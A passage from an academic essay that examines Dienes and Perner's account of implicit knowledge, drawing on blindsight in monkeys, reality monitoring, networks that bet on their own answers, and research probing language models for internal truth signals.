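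Zelazo and Frye think that the ascent routine undermines the order of explicitness, because it makes the level of factuality sufficient for the level above. Perner and Dienes answer that being able to infer something is different from already representing it. They are right, but their answer raises the question of what the inference adds.

Suppose the household robot has the record "*cup on table* is a fact", and a programmer gives it the ascent routine. It now also stores "I know that the cup is on the table". The new record is reliably accurate because the robot produces it from the record it is about. But if the robot's programs use the new record only where they already used the old one, the robot has gained no new ability. "I know that" would then add nothing, just as "it is a fact that" adds nothing for a mind with only one model of the world.

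The addition begins to matter when the facts differ from what the robot knows. For example, the robot may not know whether there is a spoon in a closed drawer. The ascent routine cannot produce "I don't know whether there is a spoon in the drawer", because it needs a recorded fact to start from. For the same reason it cannot produce "I thought the cup was on the shelf, but I was wrong". A robot that could reach such conclusions, and use them to decide when to look and whom to ask, would have some grasp of knowing as a state that it may or may not be in. The ascent routine would then give it knowledge about itself, but the grasp would have to come from something else.

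Even a thinker who has the concept of knowledge learns less from the ascent routine than the higher-order theory seems to require. One of Dienes and Perner's conditions for knowledge is that the representation was produced by a reliable process, such as sight. Someone who represents the banana's being yellow as a fact can infer that they take it to be true, but not whether they saw it or heard about it. Yet Dienes and Perner observed that conscious people can say which. The ascent routine therefore doesn't account for the ability that made the higher-order theory look plausible.

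Their discussion of memory has the same gap. Suppose someone hears a list of words that includes "butter" and later represents it as a past fact that "butter" was on the list. They can judge that it was there, but they may not remember any details of hearing it. Episodic memory, as the psychologist Endel Tulving uses the term, requires something like "I know that 'butter' was on the list because I heard it there". An ascent routine can supply "I know" but not "because I heard it there".

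People also have some self-knowledge that they can't have got from an ascent routine. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue says "I know her name", even though they can't start from "Her name is Susan". Perner and Dienes discuss this case because it might seem to break their rule that anyone who represents an attitude explicitly must also represent its content explicitly. They answer that the person explicitly represents the name in long-term memory but has no immediate knowledge of it. This answer is consistent with the rule but doesn't explain where the person's confidence comes from. Perhaps the search for the name has partly succeeded, or similar searches have usually succeeded before.

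The routine fits even less well with Rosenthal's version, on which the higher-order thought must assert that one is in the state and must not seem to result from a conscious inference. Dienes and Perner illustrate this with a participant who notices nothing when a word flashes but finds that "butter" comes easily to mind, and concludes "I must have seen the word butter". That thought doesn't make the seeing conscious. By the same standard, consciously inferring "I know that p" from "p is a fact" would not make the knowledge conscious. Either the person has to make the inference without noticing it, or Dienes and Perner have to use Carruthers's version instead.

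Carruthers's version still distinguishes the banana case from the flashed-word case. The person looking at the banana had a fact available to think about before anyone asked, whereas the participant shown the word had only the property "butter" and worked out afterwards that it probably belonged to something on the screen.

### Willed action

Dienes and Perner use the higher-order theory to explain why people are conscious of what they do deliberately. They start from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's model of two levels of control. On the lower level, routines for action compete, and the most active one is carried out. On the upper level, a supervisory system can support a new routine against an established one. Three-year-olds who have learned to sort cards by colour and are then told to sort them by shape seem to lack this support. They can state the new rule, but they go on sorting by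 colour.

Too many routines are weak for the supervisory system to simply boost whatever is weak, so it has to find the right one by its content. Dienes and Perner infer that it must represent this content and explicitly mark it as desired, so that the mind doesn't confuse it with a fact. The supervisory system would then have to be in a second-order state, one that represents a desire, which is why they think willed action is conscious.

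This inference looks too quick by the standards of Dienes and Perner's own reply to commentators. A functional marker like the household robot's GOAL tag can keep "sort by shape" from being used as information even if the system has no beliefs about what it wants. A supervisory system could search the items tagged GOAL, find the one about shape, and support the matching routine, all with only procedural knowledge that the item is a goal. Dienes and Perner need another reason to think that a child who succeeds at the task represents *wanting* to sort by shape.

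### How much depends on the higher-order theory

In *What's really doing the work here?*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) argue that Dienes and Perner promise to explain implicit and explicit knowledge in terms of what a system represents, but rely on the higher-order theory of consciousness for much of the explanation. O'Brien and Opie think this reliance makes the account less plausible and less useful, although they consider the general strategy broadly correct.

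Perner and Dienes grant that the higher-order theory is controversial. They attribute much of the controversy to philosophers' reliance on introspection, which is a good starting point but gives different people different answers in subtle cases. They think a theory of consciousness should also make predictions, and that research on implicit knowledge is a good place to test them. The higher-order theory only connects consciousness with representing one's attitude, so they use their analysis of explicitness to explain why conscious knowledge also tends to go together with voluntary control, hypothetical reasoning and correct answers to direct questions.

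Perner and Dienes also say that much of their account would still hold without the higher-order theory. Someone who prefers to call a participant's correct guesses about an artificial grammar conscious knowledge would still have to admit that participants have knowledge that they don't recognise as knowledge. Perner and Dienes regard this choice as almost a matter of terminology. They complain in a separate commentary that O'Brien and Opie's own theory attributes consciousness to too many things, and suggest that adding higher-order thoughts would make it more plausible.

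This reply is convincing about factuality. Whatever consciousness turns out to be, a bare property can influence a guess, and a record that something is not a fact can keep it out of a plan. But without the higher-order theory, Dienes and Perner have no reason to say that a person who represents something as a fact is conscious of it, and their explanation of willed action loses its last step. So O'Brien and Opie are right about consciousness, but a reader can reject that part of the account and still accept that knowing something is a fact takes more than treating it as one.

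### Monkeys that respond to a light as if there were none

Nichols and Uller challenged the account with experiments, published by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig in 1995, on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. Such damage impairs the opposite half of the visual field. Like people with blindsight, the monkeys could respond to the position of a light in the impaired half. But when they had to classify each trial as "light" or "no light", they classified lights in that half as "no light".

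*Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* reports two tests of this kind with three monkeys. In the first, the monkeys had to make one response to a single light and a different response to a pair. When one light of a pair fell in the impaired half, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the light in the good half had appeared. The second test mixed single-light trials with blank trials. The monkeys had to touch the position of the light or make a different response to indicate that no light had appeared. All three gave the no-light response when a light appeared in the impaired half, even though its brightness was above threshold.

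According to the review *Roots of blindsight*, Cowey and Stoerig showed that monkeys, like humans, classify such lights as "unseen". This goes beyond the monkeys' behaviour, which could mean either "there was no light", which is about the world, or "I didn't see a light", which is about the monkey. Nichols and Uller's challenge needs the second reading. If monkeys can represent their own seeing but not factuality, as Nichols and Uller presume, then they explicitly represent an attitude without representing factuality, and the order of explicitness that places factuality below attitude fails.

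Perner and Dienes give two replies. They can accept that monkeys represent events as seen and conclude that monkeys must also be able to represent factuality. They also compare monkeys with children with autism, who tend not to pretend either, though nobody would want to claim that these children cannot represent factuality at all.

Alternatively, they can deny that the monkeys represent their own seeing. A monkey may have learned to give the "light" response to anything that looks a certain way, such as shiny. In the impaired half of its visual field, it may register where the light is and that this is a place to press, but not that anything there is shiny. It would then respond as if there were no light without having any thought about what it saw.

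The second reply seems better because it explains the results with fewer assumptions. An even simpler explanation is that the signal from the impaired half may be strong enough to guide a choice between positions but too weak to overcome the monkey's tendency to report a blank. People with blindsight may also be cautious about reporting a stimulus, but an experimenter can ask them to guess, which is harder to do with a monkey.

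Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative metacognition*, defend a similar caution about other research on animals. They argue that estimates of risk better explain the behaviour of animals that seem to monitor their own uncertainty in some experiments, since an animal can estimate risk without representing its own state of mind. For experiments in which animals search for information, they propose a motive like curiosity, which directs questions at the environment rather than at the animal's own mind. Neither proposal rules out that animals represent facts as facts. A question about the environment may even require an animal to keep a proposition open, which was one of the signs of separating a proposition from its factuality.

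If explicit factuality is necessary for consciousness and monkeys turn out to lack this ability, the part of the visual system that lets people judge what is in front of them would have to work differently in monkeys, because it would not give them conscious experiences of what they see. Perner and Dienes accept that this follows from their account. Many people will think it more likely that monkeys do see consciously, and will conclude either that monkeys represent factuality or that consciousness doesn't require it.

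### A monitor for what is real

Imagination presents the opposite problem to blindsight, because a person can have an image of a light when there is no light. If imagining a banana and seeing one involve similar visual representations, the mind needs some way of telling them apart. Hakwan Lau and others have proposed a theory, called perceptual reality monitoring, in which a mechanism classifies a sensory signal as reflecting the world, imagination or noise.

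A judgement of this kind might be only a functional marker. Suppose someone lying in bed in the dark has a faint impression of a figure by the door. If the monitor classifies the signal as noise, the impression fades without consequences. If it classifies the signal as coming from the world, the person sits up and reaches for the lamp. The monitor only has to make the mind treat the signal one way or the other, so its knowledge of the difference between real and unreal would be merely procedural.

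Alternatively, the monitor might produce a belief that there really is somebody by the door. The person could then question that belief. They might remember that their coat is hanging there, or that they have a fever and saw things the night before, and withhold judgment until the lamp is on.

The monitor's output can differ from what the person believes. Someone with a fever may be certain that nobody is there and still see a figure standing by the door, much as people who know that two lines are equally long can go on seeing one as longer. So something other than the person's belief makes the figure look real. It seems more natural to regard the monitor's output as a marker, which normally leads to a belief but doesn't have to, than as a belief of the monitor's own that the rest of the mind overrules. It would be a strange sort of belief, since the person's best evidence doesn't change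 it.

This causes some trouble for the route from factuality to consciousness. The feverish person is conscious of seeming to see a figure, but the ascent routine can't explain how, because it would have to start from "It is a fact that somebody is there", which they don't accept. The monitor might provide another way to reach the thought "I seem to see somebody". Its signal that the impression comes from the eyes, and not from deliberate imagining, carries information about the impression's source that the ascent routine could not supply.

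If the monitor produced beliefs, Dienes and Perner's account would need less revision. Seeing something as real would already include representing it as a fact, and the ascent routine could account for the rest. But conscious perception would then require declarative knowledge that something is real, which infants and most animals are unlikely to have.

A marker requires much less, so monkeys might well have one. It could also explain the experiments with lights in another way. The monkey may report a blank trial because the monitor treats signals from the impaired half of the visual field as noise. The monkey would not have to represent its own seeing or know that anything is a fact.

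Butlin, Long and colleagues use this kind of monitoring in their indicators of consciousness for AI systems. The distinction between markers and beliefs affects how much such an indicator can show. An engineer could give the household robot a filter that compares its camera's signal with images its planner generates, lets the camera's signal update the stored information, and discards what is probably noise. The robot would then have a functional marker for perception. Whether that is evidence of consciousness depends on which theory is true, since on a higher-order theory the robot would still need to be able to represent its own perceiving.

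Dienes and Perner argue that even if an engineer built a robot that was conscious of some aspects of its world, we would have no reason to assume that it was conscious of everything its circuits represent. Some circuits may only pass information briefly to another process or solve a local problem, and the filter could be one of these. To conclude that the robot matters morally, we would need a further argument, such as one showing that it can suffer. Its ability to sort camera images from generated ones gives no reason to think that it can.

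## Trained networks: knowledge in weights and networks that judge their own answers

An engineer who builds a filter into a robot decides what the filter's states stand for, but nobody decides what the parts of a trained neural network stand for. The network consists of simple units that pass activation to each other through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes the weights until the network does its task well, so what it has learned is in its weights.

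### What a weight can represent

Perner and Dienes use the simplest kind of learning to show why weights count as representations. In a Hebbian network, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. If one unit responds to A and the other to B, the weight between them comes to reflect how regularly A and B occur together. The learning rule exists to produce this result, so the weight has the function of indicating that A and B go together. The weight is about A and B, not C or D, and it can be wrong. If a C on a dark night activates the unit for A, the weight may grow even though A and B did not occur together. A run of coincidences could also make the weight inaccurate.

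The psychologists Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999), in *Fishing with the wrong nets*, object to Dienes and Perner's whole approach because they think its representational theory of knowledge implies that only explicit knowledge can have effects. They complain that whenever behaviour shows some effect, the theory credits the person with a representation just explicit enough to explain it, which leaves nothing for implicit knowledge to explain. They believe that fully implicit knowledge exists and affects behaviour.

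Perner and Dienes take this to imply that practice can tune a pathway in the brain without forming a representation. The corresponding claim about networks would be that only patterns of activation, not weights, represent anything. Perner and Dienes reply that a weight can represent something by having the right function, even though the weight between A and B has no separate part for A that the network could reuse to represent A together with C.

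Both sides agree that weights affect what a network does, so they disagree mainly about what to call a representation. The reply works well for a Hebbian network because the learning rule makes it obvious what each weight is for. In a network with several layers that learns from its errors, one weight may contribute a little to many answers, so it is much harder to say which regularity that weight has the function of indicating. More plausibly, many weights have such a function together.

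Even in the Hebbian case, the weight indicates only how strongly A and B are linked. It does not indicate where the link holds, or whether it is a fact or only a supposition. This may be close to what Jiménez and Cleeremans mean by fully implicit knowledge.

### Why a network can't easily question what it has learned

Dienes and Perner point out that one part of a network can pass only activation to another, not the weights of its connections. The rest of the network therefore cannot represent the knowledge in those weights as accurate or inaccurate. They add that this applies to a real network and not to a simulated one. A computer that simulates a network can look up any weight, and a programmer could add a routine that lists the doubtful ones, but the routine would not be part of the network.

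This makes it hard, but not impossible, for a network to represent the status of what it has learned. One part of the network could learn about the weights in another part indirectly, from the activation they produce, much as people can form hypotheses about a skill by watching themselves use it.

Activation on its own isn't enough either. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) illustrates this with a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it on the family relationships of some Italian and English people. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to answer "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. Yet some of the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, came to respond differently to Italian and English people.

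Nationality was thus present in the network's activation, but this activation went only to the output units, where it helped produce the right name. The network could not use it for anything else, such as answering whether Maria is Italian. Cleeremans and colleagues borrow the distinction between knowledge *in* a system and knowledge *for* the system from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith.

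### Why correcting a weight is not the same as rejecting a conclusion

Many networks receive feedback about their errors, but this feedback leaves the inference already made unchallenged, as Dienes and Perner observed of the specialised rule about humans and mortality. It is therefore not a check on whether something is a fact, although it may look like one.

The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose the household robot has a unit for dark clouds and a unit for rain, with a weight *w* of 0.8 between them. On a cloudy morning the cloud unit's activation *x* is 1, so the rain unit's activation *y* is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Anything above 0.5 makes the robot store "rain today" and cancel its plan to water the garden. But the day stays dry, so the correct value *t* for the rain unit was 0. A common learning rule multiplies the error by the input and by a learning rate, here 0.25, to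 get the change in the weight:

Δw = 0.25 × (t − y) × x = 0.25 × (0 − 0.8) × 1 = −0.2

The new weight is 0.6. On the next cloudy morning the rain unit's activation is 0.6, and the robot expects rain again. If that day is dry too, the weight changes by 0.25 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.15 and falls to 0.45. Clouds then no longer make the robot expect rain.

The feedback has improved the weight, but on the evening of the first day "rain today" is still in the robot's memory and the garden is still dry. The error of −0.8 changed only the weight and didn't mark "rain today" as false or bring back the plan to water the garden. The new weight also doesn't show that the robot was wrong, because the robot would behave the same way if the weight had climbed to 0.6 after some wet days.

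To evaluate its conclusion, the robot would have to compare "rain today" with the dry ground, reject it and get out the watering can. It could do this without changing the weight, for example if it had reason to think the day was an exception. The learning rule can also correct the weight without the robot reconsidering that morning's conclusion.

### A second network that bets on the first

To evaluate an answer, a network would need some state that is about the answer. Cleeremans and Dienes write in *Computational Models of Implicit Learning* that it is not yet fully clear how a network could represent its own states as knowledge. One approach is to add a second network that takes the first network's states as input.

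Cleeremans and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to recognise digits. It had 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit. A second network received only the activation of the 5 hidden units and had to reproduce the state of all 35 units. It learned more slowly at first, but after 50 to 100 rounds of training it had reduced its error further than the first network had. In one version, the first network later regained its lead. The hidden units evidently carried information about the whole first network before that network could make good use of it.

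In another simulation, the second network had to bet on the first one's answers. The first network now had 7 input units, like the segments of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. These fed into 100 hidden units in the second network, which had two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Both networks learned at the same time, and the second was trained to bet high when the first had identified the digit correctly and low when it hadn't.

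Early in training, the first network got most digits wrong, and the second mainly bet low. After about 40 rounds, the first network was right half the time, and the second network's bets were no better than chance. Later, the first network was usually right, and the second mainly bet high. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that at the midpoint the second network gave up the safe strategy of betting low and began learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

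A simpler explanation is that the second network ignored the first one's states and bet high whenever most recent answers had been right, which would produce the same pattern. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart at the midpoint, where the first network is right half of the time and its success rate is no guide to betting. If the second network could recognise correct answers, it should have beaten chance there, but it didn't.

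### Bets on positions and letter strings

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, built three more betting networks to model experiments in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked people to bet on their own answers. One of them was G.Y., the patient with blindsight whom Marcel had also studied. As with confidence ratings, bets that don't depend on whether the answer is right suggest that people don't know when they know something.

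In two of the models, the first network learns to reproduce its input. Comparison units then compute the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit, and the second network uses a weighted sum of these differences to choose a high or low bet. The bet therefore depends on how well the first network has reproduced the input, not just on how strongly a unit is active. This is an advantage because a person can distrust a strong habit.

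For the model of G.Y., Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and to bet at the same time, then tested them on the same patterns with or without added noise. For the model of grammar learning, which had to sort letter strings, they trained the betting separately. They first trained the second network to bet high when input and output matched, using random patterns, half of which the first network was learning. They then reset the first network and trained it on the strings for a short or long time, keeping the second network's weights fixed.

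The table gives the results. A good bet is a high bet on a correct answer or a low bet on a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Correct answers | Good bets | High bets when correct | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, with noise | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Positions, without noise | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Strings, short training | 72% | 56% | 51% | 30% |
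| Strings, long training | 98% | 65% | 65% | 25% |

Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks bet at chance when there was noise, much as G.Y. failed to bet well on faint stimuli in his blind field. But the networks still bet high four times as often on correct answers as on wrong ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent but rarely bet high. G.Y. bet high on 16% of his correct answers and 23% of his wrong ones, so his bets showed no sign of this ability. The model reproduces his poor betting, but probably for a different reason.

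The share of good bets is therefore a poor measure of what the second network has learned. In all four conditions, a network that always bet high would have made more good bets than these networks, without any information about which answers were correct. The difference between the last two columns is better evidence, and it favours the betting networks. The 25% for long training means little, because only 2% of the answers were wrong. The results for strings are more interesting because the second network had never practised on strings.

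The third model learned to choose between four decks that paid out differently. Its second network received the first network's hidden-unit activations and learned to bet on whether the chosen card would win. Good betting lagged behind good choices when the second network learned slowly, but the two improved almost together when it learned fast. Pasquali and colleagues say that this network does not represent the accuracy of its knowledge, because it learned to bet as part of learning the same task. By that standard, the earlier network that bet on digits doesn't seem to represent accuracy either, since it too learned from hidden units during the task.

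### Does the bet represent that the answer is correct?

By Dienes and Perner's test, the betting units represent something, because they have two contrasting states, training has given those states a function, and a bet can be wrong. It is less clear that they indicate correctness. The network that bet on strings had learned to bet high when input and output matched. If a string breaks the rules but closely resembles familiar ones, the first network may reproduce it perfectly and so accept it by mistake. The betting network would then presumably bet high, which would be right by the standard of its training because the input and output matched.

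The network that bet on positions more plausibly indicates correctness, because its training rewarded high bets on correct answers. However, Pasquali and colleagues tested it only on patterns from its training, with or without noise, so it might only have learned which patterns to bet on. The other network can bet on new material, but its bets seem to indicate a match rather than correctness.

Even if a high bet indicates correctness, it doesn't attribute correctness to any particular answer. The household robot's tags don't either, but they affect what happens to an answer, which the bet does not. Pasquali and colleagues expect that such states could help control the first network, but they didn't model this. If a low bet made the first network examine the stimulus again, the bet would start to work as a functional marker.

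An experimenter could test whether the bet is more than a learned response by changing the payoffs, much as experimenters changed the value of a rat's food. After training, low bets would win on correct answers and high bets on wrong ones. The network would practice briefly with the new payoffs on some patterns and then be tested on others. If it had only learned which bet to make for each pattern, it would have to relearn the bets one by one. If it had a state that indicated correctness, it would only have to change how it used that state, and the new bets should also appear with patterns it had not practiced with the new payoffs. The network that bet on strings could take this test only if its weights were allowed to change again.

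Passing would still not show that the network believed its answer was correct, because a marker could produce the same result. Showing belief would require the system to use the state in reasoning it had not practised. For example, it might learn that its camera was faulty and conclude that an answer it had bet on heavily was doubtful. If the household robot had a second network that bet low on "rain today", the garden would still stay dry unless the robot could use that bet as a reason to doubt the forecast and return to its plan to water the plants.

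## Do language models carry internal markers of truth?

A large language model is also a neural network, trained mostly to predict the next word in a text. Some critics argue that such a model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) replies that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth some of the time because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

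*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy setting in which a network develops an internal marker of truth. Each training text contains two statements, and if the first is true, the second is more likely to be true as well. This makes the second statement easier to predict if the network has already detected whether the text is truthful. Real texts are presumably similar, since a text that gets the location of Paris wrong may well be wrong about Rome too. But the function of a signal that developed for this reason might be to indicate what kind of text the network is processing, rather than what is true of the world.

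### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each list. From the last token's list in the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations and, unlike its weights, differ for each text.

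To look for a truth signal, researchers feed a model many true and false statements and record its activations at the end of each one. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the true statements from the false ones using only those activations.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an especially simple kind of probe. They subtract the average activation for false statements, μ⁻, from the average for true ones, μ⁺:

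θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose true statements average (4, 1) and false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives θ = (3, −1). A new statement at (3, 1) differs from the midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), by (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying this difference by θ, number by number, and adding the products gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The sum is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

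Researchers can also use the direction to try to change what the model does. Adding θ to the average false statement turns (1, 2) into (4, 1), the average true one. If the model then treats false statements as true, it probably uses something along this direction. If its output stays the same, the probe may have found information that is in the activations but makes no difference to the task.

### Early probes and the word "not"

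In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that very accurately classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

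In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labelling statements as true or false. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction that separates the two statements in each pair. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on negated statements. They argue that consistency is too weak a guide to truth, because many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are just as consistent.

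Marks and Tegmark answered with simpler and more varied statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated ones. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger versions, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. They also checked that the probes were not just detecting how likely a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigned France the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false.

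*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-analysis, confirms that the probes detect more than wording. It reports the accuracy of a classifier given only the words of a statement, with no access to a model. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish words. The probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 in the two larger models. But when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements, the classifier got every answer wrong, and the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so that probe had not picked up truth.

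Part of the explanation may be that models compute truth in stages. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but from the fourth to the tenth layer they systematically labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar and suggested that a direction may at first represent how closely terms are associated, as Beijing and China are, which would match the truth of affirmative statements but not of negated ones.

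Their intervention shows more clearly why it is not enough that a probe can read truth from a model's activations. They gave the models two example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a statement about a Spanish word, and shifted the activations for that last statement. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard method of training probes, classified these statements about equally well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

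A direction can also change the output without reliably distinguishing true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark derived such a direction from nonfactual text that was either likely or unlikely. Its probe did worse than chance on some true and false statements, yet shifting the activations along it scored 0.70 and 0.54. Among the Spanish sentences, likely statements are nearly always true, which may explain these scores.

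The test also leaves a gap because the model only had to print TRUE or FALSE, and a signal that controls this label need not affect anything else. The household robot with the extra printing routine could have passed a test like this, though its printout played no part in its plans. A better test would shift the activations for a statement and look at how the model uses that statement. In an example of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make the model more likely to recommend the newspaper.

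### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism with which a model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write. This is very close to what Perner and Dienes call a functional marker. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what a probe reads from the state is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
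- *Coherence*: the readings are roughly consistent with each other, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to sentences with "and", "or" and "not".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, for example both cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model tends to rely on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, when it determines its output.

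A functional marker has to meet the condition of use, because its effects are what make it a marker. It needs much less accuracy. It can be wrong about a particular item, but if it were never right, it is hard to see how training could have given it the function of indicating facts. Coherence is not necessary, because a system could tag both "the cup is on the table" and "the table is empty" as information without detecting the conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, which makes the state useful to researchers. A model could rely on one marker for geography and another for arithmetic.

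Language models may carry something like internal markers of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both a general truth direction and directions specific to particular domains. The general direction is good for detection, but the specific ones are better for changing what a model does. One possible explanation in the paper is that the general direction is only a mixture of the specific ones, and that the specific ones are what affect the model's behaviour. If so, the probe that generalises best measures a mixture that the model doesn't use as a single signal.

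### Familiar names and a suppressed refusal

The best-understood marker of this sort tracks whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. Strengthening these features could make the model refuse to answer questions about famous people or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, so the later training seems to have reused an existing signal.

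Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in one of their own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it, refusing is the model's default response, and features for known names suppress it. Together, the two lines of research suggest the following sequence when somebody asks which sport a certain person plays:

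1. The tokens of the name activate features for familiar or unfamiliar names.
2. The features behind the response "I don't know" are active by default.
3. If the name is familiar, its features suppress them. Attention brings what the model has stored about the person to the last token, and the model names the sport.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal. The features for unknown names also disrupt the attention that would normally carry facts about a person forward.

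Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Let *f* be the strength of the familiar-name signal, and suppose the model refuses when 1 − 1.2*f* is above 0.5. For a basketball star, *f* is 0.9 and the result is −0.08, so the model correctly answers "basketball". For a name that never appeared in its training data, *f* is 0.1 and the result is 0.88, so it refuses. For someone whose name has appeared in a few lists of conference guests, *f* might be 0.5, which gives 0.4, so the model doesn't refuse. It has stored nothing about this person and sport, but it still has to produce a next word, and the most likely word after "She plays" is the name of some popular sport.

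Anthropic's researchers suspect that many invented answers arise this way. People make a similar error when they accept a claim because it sounds familiar.

This signal meets the condition of use, because changing it changes whether the model answers. But it doesn't mark anything as true, because it responds to a name before there is any answer that could be true or false. According to the forum post, steering the feature in Google's small Gemma 2 model works even when the stored information is wrong. When asked in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the mechanism worked on this error as it would on a fact.

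The mechanism also reverses the default that Gilbert and colleagues attributed to people, which is to accept what they are told. A model that refuses unless it recognises the name is more like the librarian who tags only nonfiction, and who therefore makes an error when she tags a novel.

### Truth in the world or in the conversation

Marks and Tegmark admit that their simple statements can't separate truth from common opinion. "Paris is in France" is true, most people believe it, most texts agree with it, and a chat model will assert it when asked, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also distinguishes getting the facts right from being faithful to a supplied text, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article has to repeat the mistake.

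Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by changing the text before a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probe readings generally respond to supporting and contradicting sentences earlier in the text. Moving a premise's representation along the truth direction also affected the conclusion's position on it, so the direction seems to play some part in inference. But irrelevant sentences often changed the readings too.

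Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. They added each possible answer to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, a probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. Then they added a short exchange in which the user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave two wrong answers. The probe's readings reversed, and wrong answers now looked "factual". The probe seems to have learned to detect which response was appropriate in context.

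Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite days, so it had to rely on something that stays the same when the model answers in reverse. They tested it on conversations in which a model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious, or speaks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The probe's readings hardly changed for general science questions, but they reversed again for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model also went from answering 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly with no conversation before them to answering none correctly afterwards, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

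Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself. When the script was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker.

Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for questions about the sun hardly changed. The results fit best with a signal for what the current speaker would sincerely maintain, rather than simply for what the preceding text contains. The signal doesn't track truth in the world either, since the facts about the sun and chakras were the same throughout. A storyteller doesn't claim that the story is true, but someone who has been playing a god for several turns is still in that role when the next question arrives. Lampinen and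 colleagues also favour role play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation. However, they tested only a few conversations, and because they took their readings after the answer had begun, they could not check whether the signal helped to produce it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different result with historical characters. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) play figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims that were respectable in their day, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Telling the model to be Darwin, or giving it facts from his life, made it speak in character but had little effect on the truth probes. Training it on 300 questions and answers in character also had little effect on them.

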